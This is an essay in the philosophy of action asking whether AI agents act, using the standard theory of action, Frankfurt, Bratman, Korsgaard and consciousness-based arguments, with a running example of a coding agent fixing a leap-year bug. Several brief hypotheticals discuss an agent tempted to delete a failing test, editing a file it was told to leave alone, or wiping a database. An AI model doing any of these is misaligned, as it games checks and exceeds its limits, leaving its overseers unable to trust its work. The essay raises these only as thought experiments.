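# Can Machines Have Agency? Human, Simulated and Non-Human Agency Compared

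## What agency is and what the dispute is about

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely undergo events or pass them on. If you raise your arm to hail a taxi, you act. If a doctor lifts your arm to examine your shoulder, the arm moves in the same way, but the doctor is the one acting. People act, and so do cats stalking birds and ants building nests, at least in some sense in which a fire burning a log does not. Whether machines can act is disputed. The dispute used to be mostly academic, but software companies now sell programs they call "agents", which take an instruction in plain English and work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. Whether such a program acts, or things merely happen in it, depends on what goes on inside it and on what acting requires, and philosophers disagree about both.

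### The standard theory of action

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. Much of the philosophy of action since then has been an attempt to answer him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, the most widely accepted answer is that the movement is an action because certain mental states of yours caused it. This is the standard theory of action, developed mainly by the American philosopher Donald Davidson.

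In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) starts from how people ordinarily explain what they do. A full explanation names something the person wanted, valued or thought she ought to do, and her belief that her action was a way of doing it. Davidson calls this pair the "primary reason" for the action. His controversial claim is that the primary reason is also the action's cause.

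Davidson held that reasons are causes because this explains which of a person's reasons they acted on. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that the wish for a haircut, not the wish for soda, caused him to go. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another account of that difference. Some philosophers have offered one based on what Larry would have done if Gus had run out of soda, but most have sided with Davidson.

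A single event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. His single movement counts as an action because he meant to do at least one of these things. On this theory, if a program wipes a database while tidying up a folder, it has acted as long as it meant to do at least one thing it did, even if it did not mean to wipe the database.

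The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had explained action through intentional action in 1957, before Davidson did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* credits both with what it terms the standard conception of action. The causal part is Davidson's, and Anscombe's work became the basis of its main rival, the view that acting intentionally consists, roughly, in having a special practical knowledge of what one is doing. Later causal theorists also treated intentions as a separate element alongside beliefs and desires, since a person can want clean teeth and know where the dentist is for years without going.

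But the cause has to work in the right way, which is very hard to specify. Davidson himself gave the classic example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief together caused exactly the movement that would get him what he wanted, yet he never chose to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

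Some deviant chains run outside the body, and those are easier to handle. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Here we can say that the death did not follow the man's plan. The climber's case is harder because the chain goes wrong before he has done anything. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop propose that his movement lacks sensitivity. If the rope had been stickier, a man intentionally letting go would have worked his fingers differently, whereas a nervous spasm would not have adjusted. Harry Frankfurt proposed focusing less on what came before a movement and more on what guides it while it is under way. Neither idea has won general agreement. There is still no standard solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of finding one.

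The climber's case matters for machines because it shows that a system could produce the right behaviour, even because of inner states with the right content, and still not act. Those states must also guide its behaviour. But the standard theory does not require neurons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that states such as beliefs and desires would cause the right movements in the right way. A machine could have that organisation in principle. Whether any machine does is far from obvious, unless one holds, with Daniel Dennett, that a system has beliefs and goals whenever treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well.

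### The computer scientist's agent

Computer science students learn a much thinner definition, in which an agent is anything one can regard as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, the parts that change something outside. A person qualifies, with eyes as sensors and hands as actuators, and so does a thermostat. Computer scientists call an agent "rational" if it does as well as its environment allows, and the designer often decides what counts as doing well.

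This definition is fine for engineering, because it lets people compare a robot with a trading program without first settling what a mind is. But it leaves the word "acting" unexplained, so it can't help anyone who wants to know what acting is.

An argument about machine agency can fail by using "agent" in two senses. "The program is an agent" is true in the computer scientist's sense and "agents do things for reasons" is true in the philosopher's, so it doesn't follow that the program does things for reasons. Facal (2026) calls this "conceptual slippage" in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, his report on a symposium that the Montreal research consortium IVADO held in May 2026. He finds it in both scientific and public talk about what AI systems decide, choose and intend. Audrey Durand, a computer scientist who spoke there, pointed out that researchers have long used human-centred words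 such as "training" without misleading one another. She thinks more capable systems have made the habit riskier, because readers can no longer easily tell when "wanting" or "deciding" is a metaphor.

One example is Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to a programming agent built on the company's Claude language models. Anthropic explains that without tools, Claude can only respond with text, and that with tools, "Claude can act". It adds that each category of tool represents "a different kind of agency". An engineer will take this to mean that the model's output can now change files on a computer, but a philosopher would need much more argument before accepting that Claude acts or has agency.

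### Minimal, intentional and rational agency

Very simple organisms also pose a problem for the standard theory. If agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions, then these organisms have no agency, although they seem to do things for themselves. One reply is that the theory describes one kind of agency and that there are others.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed a division of this sort at the IVADO symposium. As Facal summarises it, minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and the ability to adapt to it, and involves no claim about beliefs. Intentional agency, the level the standard theory describes, adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on one's own beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons.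 A smoker who has a craving and knows where the cigarettes are can act intentionally. When she asks herself whether the craving is worth giving in to, she also exercises rational agency. Sebo associates this level above all with adult humans.

Some philosophers define even minimal agency more strictly than Sebo does. They hold that it requires a living body that keeps itself in existence, which would exclude every current machine.

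He advises asking which of these capacities AI systems have, and which of them matters for the problem at hand, rather than whether the systems are "really" agents. That seems right, but it doesn't end the disagreement, because people who accept all three definitions can still disagree about whether a given program has any beliefs.

Moral agency is the kind of agency that makes praise, blame and obligation appropriate, and something can act without having it. A dog that takes a steak from the table acts, and on most views acts on a desire, but it has not done wrong in the way a thief has. So we could find that a machine acts without establishing that it is appropriate to blame it.

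Consciousness is also separate from agency, or at least a link between them has to be argued for. To be conscious, in the relevant sense, is to have subjective experiences. People often act intentionally with little conscious thought about their reasons. Davidson's example is a cook who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste without the reason crossing his mind. Davidson counted this as intentional because the cook would have reasoned that way had he been aware of his own attitudes. The example shows only that a particular reason need not be conscious at the time, since the cook himself is conscious throughout. It is harder to say whether something with no experience at all could act. Some philosophers tie agency to subjective experience, and Patricia Gautrin, who works on AI ethics at the Université de Montréal, told the symposium that on such accounts even a very sophisticated AI system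 may fall short of genuine moral agency. Facal reports that Gautrin herself defended the view that moral decision-making does not require experience. Tegan Maharaj, of HEC Montréal, argued that the forms of agency that matter in many questions of governance and safety do not require consciousness either.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, which is a neural network: a huge collection of adjustable numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers train it in two ways. First, they run enormous amounts of writing through the network, have it predict each next fragment of a word, and adjust the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is off. A network trained this way can write by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to the text.

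The second kind of training is reinforcement learning. The network produces whole answers, or whole attempts at a task, and people or automatic checks score them. The training software then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming, the check may simply be whether the code runs correctly. Neither kind of training writes a goal into the program as a line that one could look up, but people choose what earns the reward. According to Facal, Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning at Humboldt University Berlin, argued at the symposium that such systems show rudimentary goal-directedness and influence over their environment, but remain agents only in a limited sense because designers specify the goals from outside.

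A trained model by itself only produces text. To make an AI agent, engineers wrap the model in ordinary software that runs a loop. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes one such loop step by step. The software sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, such as "read this file" or "run this command". The model's output may include a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model for another round. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool request. So when an agent edits a file, the model writes the request and the software makes the change.

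Memory in such a system is mostly this growing text. When the text gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, which can lose details. A new session begins without the earlier conversation, although Anthropic's agent saves notes to a file and loads the beginning of that file in the next session. The user can interrupt at any point and can require the software to ask permission before it edits anything.

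### A failing test, and three things to compare it with

Suppose a programmer maintains an online shop's software. Its tests are short pieces of code that run the program on a known case and compare the result with the correct answer. One test fails. An order placed on 28 February 2028 for next-day delivery should arrive on 29 February, but the program gives 1 March. The programmer tells an AI agent to make the failing test pass.

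The agent runs the test and reads the error message. It opens the file that calculates dates and writes a plan, which is that the code assumes 28 days in every February and needs a check for leap years. It edits the file and runs the test again. The test still fails. The new error message joins the text, and the model's next output is a revised plan: a second file has its own table of month lengths, and that needs changing as well. The agent edits the second file, the test passes, and the agent reports that it has finished. (Verbs like "reads" and "plans" describe the outward course of events here. Whether they are literally true is what the dispute is about.)

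The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It chemically compares the current concentration of sugar with the concentration a moment ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. It has no plan, and nothing that looks much like a belief about where the food is. But it needs the food to go on existing, and nobody assigned it the task of finding it.

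A classic chess program is nearly the reverse. It stores a description of the board, works out possible moves and the replies to them, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best outcome it can force. That looks much more like acting on a picture of the world. But checkmate does the program no harm, and winning is its goal only because programmers gave it that goal.

A human programmer could also have fixed the bug. Teachers at the University of Maryland describe real software engineering in almost the same steps as the agent's: read unfamiliar code, form a plan, edit, run the tests, interpret the failures, fix them. The programmer can also decide that the test is wrong, that the shop should give up next-day delivery, or that she is sick of the job. The AI agent's outward behaviour is far more like hers than like that of the other two, and it can even produce the sentence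 "this test is wrong". But it looks more like the chess program in where its task came from.

### Three verdicts

One view is that the AI agent acts. Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, gave the symposium a broad definition of agency that favours this view. Facal reports that, for Martin, agency requires representations of the world, motivational states such as goals, and the capacity to affect the environment in light of both. Something in the AI agent tracks the state of the code, something directs it towards a passing test, and its edits depend on both. A critic will question whether these two things are really a representation and a goal. Martin himself claimed only that the threshold for agency may be lower than people tend to assume.

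Another verdict is that the AI agent carries out someone else's action. The programmer fixes the bug, using the agent as her tool. Two speakers at the symposium gave grounds for this verdict, though neither stated it in those terms. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, of McGill University, argued that agency in the philosophical sense includes pursuing ends of one's own, and that the goals of AI systems come from outside. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, also of the Université du Québec à Montréal, drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of purpose in themselves, and artefacts, which get their purposes from others. But an assigned goal can't settle the question alone, because the programmer still acts when she fixes a bug her boss assigned to her. Sebo warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, whose own aims depend heavily on biology and upbringing.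 Defenders of this verdict need to show that the programmer makes the assignment her own in some way that the AI agent does not.

The last view is that the agent only simulates acting. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told the symposium that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they are statistical systems reproducing patterns in the language they were trained on. If so, the plan about leap years is only text like that which programmers write before an edit, and no planning took place. This claim is stronger than the one about borrowed goals, because it denies that the agent has goals even in the way an employee has goals set by someone else. Because the claim is about what happens inside the model, more repaired programs would not refute it, but evidence about the states that produce the repairs might.

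## Human agency as reflection and self-government

A programmer whose boss tells her to fix a bug gets her goal from someone else, just as the AI agent does. But she can ask whether the job is worth doing, and then do it, argue with her boss or resign. Several philosophers think that this ability to endorse or reject her own motives makes her actions her own in a way that no other animal's are. If they are right, adult human agency differs in kind from other forms of agency because people govern themselves, and clever behaviour alone would not show that a machine does the same.

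### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt located this ability in the structure of a person's desires. In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, he grants that many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do one thing or another. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, and Frankfurt holds that having such volitions is what distinguishes a person.

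Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins, it overpowers him much as an outside force would. The willing addict is happy with his addiction. If his craving faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, according to the teaching text *Frankfurt's Theory*. The wanton addict may also feel both desires, but he doesn't care which wins.

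A wanton who is addicted to a drug can reason carefully and well about how to get his next dose, but he never asks whether to want it.

The failing-test agent is good at finding ways to make the test pass, as its search for the second file showed. Even if we generously grant that something in it works as a desire for the test to pass, nothing in the episode looks like a view about whether that desire should move it, so on Frankfurt's account the agent is at best a wanton.

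The case is harder if the agent writes that deleting the test to make it pass is tempting but that it should resist. This may express a second-order volition, or it may reflect a conflict between two first-order aims, getting the test to pass and leaving the shop with working code, with the word "tempting" taken from human writing. To have a second-order volition, the agent would need an internal state that is about its own tendency to take shortcuts and that helps keep that tendency in check. We can't tell from the sentence alone whether it has such a state.

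### Plans as commitments

Frankfurt considers his addicts at a single moment, but most of what adults do takes longer. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks that how people organise their lives over time most needs explaining. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which are nearly always partial.

Suppose you decide on Monday to visit your sister on Friday. That settles the question, so you don't weigh it up again every morning. You now have to work out how to get there, and some options are ruled out, such as a dentist's appointment on Friday afternoon. Your sister can also make plans that rely on yours. A mere desire commits you to much less. You can rationally want both to visit her and to spend Friday in bed, but you can't rationally intend both. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) lists the norms that apply to plans: they should be consistent, include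 the necessary means, and be reasonably stable. People need plans like this partly because their time and attention are limited, and they would get very little done if they kept reopening every question.

Sticking to a plan is not always self-government, though. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) uses the example of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can't steer towards the sirens. Ulysses successfully manages his future conduct, but when the sirens sing, the rope controls him. To govern herself over time, a person must act from her own standpoint at each stage, and the stages must connect. On Monday she intends her Friday action to come from an intention she will still have then, and on Friday she acts to follow through on Monday's decision. Bratman compares this to two people doing something together.

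Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, shows what goes wrong without the connection. If he decides to stay and then decides to fight, each choice may express something he values. But by switching, he governs himself less over time than if he had stuck with either choice.

The failing-test agent does fairly well here. Its plan requires it to work out how to reach its aim, and narrows its search. When the test fails again, it keeps its overall aim and changes only the sub-plan. Bratman's example of a healthy change of plan is a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still intends to get the degree. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also credits current agents with revising plans and checking their progress, but adds that something outside them, usually a user's request, starts most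 of them.

It is less clear whether the agent is committed to its plan. The plan stays in its running text, so later edits depend on it and fit with it. But if someone secretly replaced the plan with an equally sensible one that the model never wrote, the agent would probably carry on just as smoothly. A person might also follow a forged note in her own handwriting, but she could remember deciding otherwise and object. The agent has little besides the text on which to base an objection. The notes it saves for later sessions don't establish commitment, since a note binds its reader only if she takes it as her own decision. The software's rule that the agent must ask before editing is closer to Ulysses's rope, since it holds whether or not the agent accepts it.

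A program does not have intentions just because one of its parts is labelled "intention". Engineers have built programs with parts labelled this way for decades. Ferreira credits Bratman's theory with a founding role in belief-desire-intention systems, which keep separate records of the information they treat as true, their goals and the plans they have adopted. A record can guide a program without being a commitment in Bratman's sense, just as a shopping list can guide a shopper without intending to buy anything. Experiments on whether language models plan internally provide more direct evidence of intention than labels do.

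Bratman may be wrong about human planning. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), an anonymised conference abstract, challenges his theory with reinforcement learning, which cognitive scientists also use to model how people and animals choose. In one version of the model, an agent learns what each action tends to lead to, then simulates sequences of actions before choosing. The evidence comes from two-stage tasks, in which a first choice makes some later options more likely than others. When experimenters change those odds or the rewards for the later options, people's first choices shift too, which suggests that they look ahead. The abstract concludes that planning simply is deliberation by simulation. If so, people choose ends and means together, and intentions do not end deliberation before planning starts.

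If that's right, lacking a separate state of commitment isn't enough to disqualify the agent as a planner, since people may plan without one too. But short laboratory tasks are weak evidence about long-term plans, such as getting a law degree. A student who decided on law in March doesn't normally rerun the choice in September, and Bratman thinks plans spare us the work of simulating everything again. People may well plan by simulation and then treat the result as settled.

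### Making oneself one agent

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, makes the strongest claim of the group. She holds that people make themselves into agents by acting, rather than first existing as complete agents who then act. The review *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* summarizes her view of action as constituting yourself as the cause of some end. To be a cause, you must take means that will bring the end about. For the cause to be you, rather than some impulse working in you, you must act on a principle that you as a whole can stand behind. The reviewer finds this notion of unity problematic.

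Korsgaard compares an agent to a house. A house's walls and roof are arranged to provide shelter, so a house with no roof fails by a standard that applies to it because it is a house. She thinks the principles of practical reason are standards of this kind for agents. Someone who acts badly would then be a badly made agent, as a leaky house is a badly made house. Critics doubt that she can explain bad action. If following rational principles is what makes you an agent, it is unclear who is acting when you break them.

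Korsgaard does not deny that animals act. According to Kohler (2021), she holds that an animal's instincts serve as its principles. It perceives some things as to be eaten and others as to be run from, and this guides it without its knowing that any standard is involved. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, Korsgaard says that people differ because they can evaluate what moves them and change their conduct to match. A hungry person can ask whether her hunger is a good reason to take the last sandwich. Korsgaard (2010) uses "normative self-government" to mean the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that you ought to do it. She believes that non-rational animals lack this capacity but denies that this makes human beings superior to them.

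Korsgaard notes in *The Activity of Reason* that we call a person rational either when her beliefs and actions conform to rational principles or when she consciously guides her deliberations by them. The failing-test agent's behaviour plainly conforms to some of these principles, since it takes suitable means and drops a hypothesis that fails. A rule in its instructions, such as "don't change the tests", or a sentence in its own output about what it ought to do can also affect its behaviour. This goes further than instinct because the rule appears in words. But Korsgaard's question is whether the agent accepts the rule as its own and could reject it for a reason, and we can't tell that from its obedience.

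Unlike a cat, the agent may also have nothing that is good for it. Korsgaard (2022), in *Precis of fellow creatures*, says that ends of action came into the world when animals evolved, because animals pursue what is good for them. As far as we know, the agent does not benefit when a test passes.

### Sorting the agent's abilities

The psychologist Albert Bandura reached a similar view through research on how people regulate their own behaviour. He argued that human agency has four core features. Intentionality means forming intentions and plans for carrying them out. Forethought means setting goals and anticipating outcomes, so that people act now with an imagined future in mind. Self-reactiveness is the ability to motivate and correct oneself by comparing one's performance with one's standards. Self-reflectiveness is the ability to examine one's own thoughts, motives and abilities, including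 whether one is capable of a given task.

The list is useful because the agent does something that corresponds to each item. It writes a plan, in which it predicts that the test will pass once the code recognises leap years. It checks the result and corrects itself, and if asked it will assess its own work, sometimes accurately. The word "self" is harder to apply, because the standard it checks against is a test written by the shop's programmers, and its assessment may or may not draw on any access to how it produced the work. Chai and Railton (2025) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that, for now, people mostly specify the ends of such systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans, whereas people also form and change their own ends.

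We can grant that the agent keeps to a plan, finds ways to achieve its aim and corrects its mistakes. The dispute is over whether it endorses that aim, whether it could reject it, and whether its present decisions commit it later.

### Swanepoel's conditions

Danielle Swanepoel turned accounts like these into a test for machines in her chapter *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Agency?* (in *The Mind-Technology Problem*, edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito, 2021). She identifies four conditions for agency that Frankfurt, Bratman, Korsgaard and David Velleman have in common. On her account, an agent must meet all four. It must be able to reflect and deliberate, be aware of itself in time, be critically aware of its environment, and have freedom of choice.

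Swanepoel realises that conditions drawn from accounts of people will favour people, so she also writes a version that machines can meet more easily. She replaces "desires" with goals and "awareness" with the ability to compute. She allows that AI can then, with a stretch of the imagination, meet the condition on reflection, since a program can rank its goals and compute that they affect what it does. Awareness of the environment is an easier condition, which even a robotic vacuum cleaner meets by mapping a room. AI barely meets the condition on awareness of time. A system may store its past and predict its next steps, but Swanepoel thinks an agent's future has to matter to it, and she doubts that an AI system's future matters to the system.

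Swanepoel argues that AI has no freedom of choice. If one person stops at a red light when she could cross, and another stays put because someone has chained her to a post, only the first is following the rule. Swanepoel concludes that to follow a norm you must be able to break it on purpose. She can cite Korsgaard here, who argued that a principle we can't violate can't guide us. Swanepoel says an AI system can't act against its programming, so it never really follows norms and doesn't have agency.

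That argument is weaker than it looks, because "programming" can mean two things. It can mean whatever physically produces a machine's behaviour. A machine can't act against that, but a person can't act against whatever in her brain produces her behaviour either. It can also mean the rules the machine is supposed to follow, which it can break. Swanepoel says that she is mainly discussing systems that run on explicit rules, and she discusses neural networks only briefly. The failing-test agent runs on a trained network, and an instruction in its text influences its output without guaranteeing it, so the agent might edit the second file even when told to leave it alone.

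The edit might be a malfunction rather than deliberate rule-breaking, as when a faulty chess program makes an illegal move. It would count as defiance only if it happened because the agent recognised the rule and set it aside for a reason. Whether that is so depends on the agent's inner states, and knowing that someone programmed or trained the agent doesn't settle it.

This condition is also odd in an account that is partly Frankfurt's. Frankfurt famously denied that a person must have been able to do otherwise to be morally responsible for what he did. In his counterexamples, as the philosopher Greenspan describes them, someone acts on a decision made for his own reasons, unaware that other causes would have produced the same result anyway. If Frankfurt is right, what matters is how the action came about, and an agent with no alternative could still act for its own reasons.

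### Who endorses the endorser?

Frankfurt's hierarchy faces a regress. The unwilling addict's craving is supposed to be foreign to him because he has a second-order desire not to act on it. But a second-order desire is only another desire, and he may have got it from a puritanical father and be glad to lose it. He then seems to need a third-order desire to settle which of the two he sides with, and a fourth to support the third. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, regards the dilemmas in Frankfurt's essay as self-imposed.

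Frankfurt replied that a person can end the regress to ever higher levels of desire by identifying decisively with one of her desires. He later added that she does this wholeheartedly when no conflict about it remains at the higher level. Velleman objected that someone may be free of such conflict, and satisfied with his motives, because he is depressed, bored or lazy, in which case the agent seems to play no part in producing the action. He proposed that a drive to make sense of what one is doing plays the agent's part. You can question any particular desire, but you can't step back from this drive, because questioning your desires is already a way of trying to make sense of yourself.

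Bratman instead stops the regress by appealing to a person's plans and policies, including policies about how much weight to give various considerations. These tie her thought and action together over the years. When they form a coherent standpoint, acting from it counts as governing herself, and no further desire has to approve it. Korsgaard would say that the principles of reason need no backing from another desire because nobody can be an agent without them.

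I think these replies are good enough to keep the general position alive, but they also make it less hostile to machines.

 

Velleman and Bratman both stop the regress by appealing to the role that some state plays in a person's mental life. Neither needs a hidden self that chooses among the person's desires, and Bratman rejects "a little person in the head who is pulling the strings". If self-government consists in how the parts of a mind work together, a machine with the right organisation could have it too. Ruling that out in principle requires a further premise, such as that only a conscious or living thing can have a standpoint.

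### Acting without reflecting

A baby reaches for a toy, a cat stalks a bird, and a driver brakes before she has time to think. None of them consults a second-order desire. If agency requires reflection, none of them seems to act, and adults seem to act only rarely, since they do most things without reflecting.

The driver is the easier case for defenders, who can say that agency requires the capacity to reflect, which she has even when she isn't using it. She could later ask herself whether she should have been driving so fast, and slow down. Her journey is also part of a plan, and plans are useful partly because she needn't keep thinking about them. According to Bratman, plans stay stable partly through unreflective habits of not reconsidering them.

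This doesn't help with the baby or the cat, which lack the capacity, and even older children have it only in part. Swanepoel cites a study by Cassidy and colleagues in which three-year-olds choosing a present for a parent tended to pick what they would have liked themselves. She accepts the consequence, and opens her chapter by remarking that we are unlikely to count a two-year-old as an agent, and so don't hold the child accountable. But accountability concerns moral agency, and a two-year-old who climbs on a chair to reach the biscuits is surely acting.

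The philosophers whose accounts Swanepoel combines mostly don't go so far. Frankfurt's wantons have desires and act on them but lack personhood. Korsgaard's animals act from instinct. Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the idea that we are purposive agents and that adult humans "are more than that". So these accounts are best read as describing the fullest form of agency rather than the only one. That form may still differ in kind from the others, because a creature that can refuse its own desires relates to all of them in a new way.

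The failing-test agent has not shown that it governs itself, but it could still act without self-government, as a cat does. We cannot simply place it between the cat and the programmer, because it states plans and rules in words, which no cat can do, but it is far from clear that it has desires, which the cat and even a wanton have.

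## Agency as requiring a conscious mind

The failing-test agent may feel nothing, which is one reason to doubt that it has desires as a cat does. Some philosophers hold that anything without conscious experiences has no real beliefs or desires and can't act, even if it can fix bugs.

### Himma's argument

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), begins with the difference between a dog and a tree. A dog performs acts. A tree grows leaves, but it doesn't do so by performing an act. Himma's explanation is that agents are intentional beings. Coeckelbergh (2009), who follows Himma's account, spells this out: an action results from a mental state such as a desire or an intention. The state need not be free or rational, so a cat can be an agent, but a plant can't. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

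1. Something acts only if an intentional state, such as a desire, causes what it does.
2. Only conscious beings have intentional states.
3. So a machine that isn't conscious performs no actions.

Himma allows that a manufactured thing could be an agent if it met the conditions. He concludes that whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious, which he doesn't rule out.

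He argues separately that moral agency requires free choice and a knowledge of right and wrong. He says praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. He could be right about that even if unfeeling machines act, since a thing can act without being a moral agent, as his dog does.

The first step is close to the standard theory of action. Philosophers who accept minimal agency will reject it, but most others will not object, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second step.

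### From beliefs to consciousness

Davidson's cook, who seasons the stew without thinking about why, counts against the second step if that step means that a belief must be conscious whenever someone acts on it. Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) adds the case of Kaitlyn, who packs her passport for Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country. She need not think of this belief as she packs, and holding it doesn't feel like anything.

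John Searle defended a more careful version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). According to his "connection principle", an unconscious state is mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. Kaitlyn's belief meets this condition because she can bring it to mind. The growth of the fatty sheath around her nerve fibres also affects how she thinks, but it could never become conscious, so it isn't mental.

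Searle's reason is that thoughts present things in one way rather than another. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, though they are the same stuff. Searle thought that no description of the man's behaviour or his neurons could settle which of the two he wants. What settles it is how the desire would present water to him if it became conscious. If so, nothing in the failing-test agent is a plan about leap years unless it could become a conscious one. (Searle's better-known argument, that running a program only simulates understanding, is a separate one.)

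But the man will walk to a tap and ignore a bottle labelled "H2O". Functionalists, who define beliefs and desires by the role they play, will say that enough differences like this make his desire a desire for water rather than H2O. Searle answered that behaviour always fits more than one interpretation. Even so, his principle has a serious drawback. Psychologists explain vision and speech comprehension partly by inner states that nobody can bring to mind, and on Searle's view those states aren't mental.

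A defender of Himma could make a still weaker claim, that a being must have some conscious states to have any beliefs. Kaitlyn is no counterexample to that, since she is conscious of plenty of other things. Semler tries to rule it out by asking us to imagine a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions are all unfelt. But perhaps unfelt beliefs are beliefs only because they belong to someone who also has felt ones. Similarly, any one banknote could be counterfeit, but not all of them could be, because a counterfeit needs genuine notes to imitate.

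Anyone who says that an agent's beliefs must be felt has to explain what the feeling contributes, and the leading theories of belief offer little help. One holds that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it. Functionalist theories define a belief by its causes and effects. Dennett and other interpretivists attribute beliefs based on patterns of behaviour. As Semler points out, none of these theories requires feeling. Himma's second step therefore needs a different theory of belief, and the standard theory of action doesn't provide one.

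His argument is stronger for desire. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, so that wanting something involves enjoying, or looking forward to, getting it. Semler objects that if getting what you want causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. But a pleasure theorist can reply that a desire is a tendency to be pleased, much as fragility is a tendency to break, and that a thing that could never be pleased would have no such tendency. Still, the more popular view, which Semler shares, is that a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action. On that view, we should ask whether something in the failing-test agent plays this role, and we can ask this without knowing whether the agent feels anything.

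### The experience of acting

Another reason to link action with consciousness is that acting usually feels like something. When you reach for a cup, the movement seems to be your doing. The philosopher Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II, made this experience central to his account of action. In *Action and Agency in Artificial Intelligence*, Onyeukaziri (2023) argues against treating human and artificial agents alike, drawing on Wojtyła's idea that a person who acts experiences herself as the action's cause and creator.

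But the feeling of acting and the action itself don't always occur together. Mylopoulos, in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, describes patients who experience their own movements as someone else's. One complained that "My grandfather hypnotized me and now he moves my foot up and down". If this man was in fact moving his foot on purpose, he was acting without feeling that he was. Other patients don't realise that they are paralysed, and sometimes report moving a limb that hasn't moved, so they have the feeling of acting even though no action took place.

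Skilled action is a more everyday example. Semler notes that drivers often aren't aware of every press of the brake. But a driver may still dimly feel the pedal, and both she and the patients are conscious. These cases make it hard to insist that every action must be experienced as an action, though none of them involves a being that acts without any experience.

Lynne Rudder Baker's argument relies on the first-person perspective rather than feeling. As *Machine Intentions* sets it out, intending requires such a perspective, machines lack one, and so machines aren't agents in their own right. On this view, to intend to post a letter, I must think of the person who will post it as myself, not merely as someone who happens to be me. The failing-test agent can write "I will change the second file", but its use of "I" is weak evidence that it has a first-person perspective. Baker's first premise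 is disputed. Semler cites Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who deny that action requires first-person states, and Sebastián, who thinks moral agency does require them but leaves open whether they have to be conscious.

### Companies and states

We say that a company sued its supplier or a state broke a treaty, though few people believe that either has experiences of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such statements can be literally true, because a group is an agent if it has its own judgements and goals and acts on them.

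List and Pettit show that a group's judgements need not be just its members' judgements added up. Suppose a board of three will open a factory only if doing so is both legal and affordable. Ana thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is legal but too expensive. Cara thinks it is affordable but illegal. There is a majority for each condition, but Ben and Cara both oppose opening the factory. If the board's rule is to vote on the two conditions and do what follows, the company will open the factory against the judgement of most of its directors.

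So the company can be committed to a conclusion that most of its directors reject, and it can act on that conclusion without feeling anything itself. Yet Ana, Ben and Cara are conscious, and the company could do nothing without them. Semler recognises that someone who thinks agency requires consciousness can make this reply, and she doesn't rest her case on groups. If companies do act, their example shows that an agent need not itself be conscious. It doesn't settle whether there must be consciousness somewhere in the system, and the failing-test agent has no directors to supply it.

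### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends a narrower claim than Himma's, that moral agency requires sentience, which she defines as the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experience. Véliz concludes that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents. She defines an agent only roughly, as something that can be the source of action, and she doesn't try to show that unfeeling things perform no actions.

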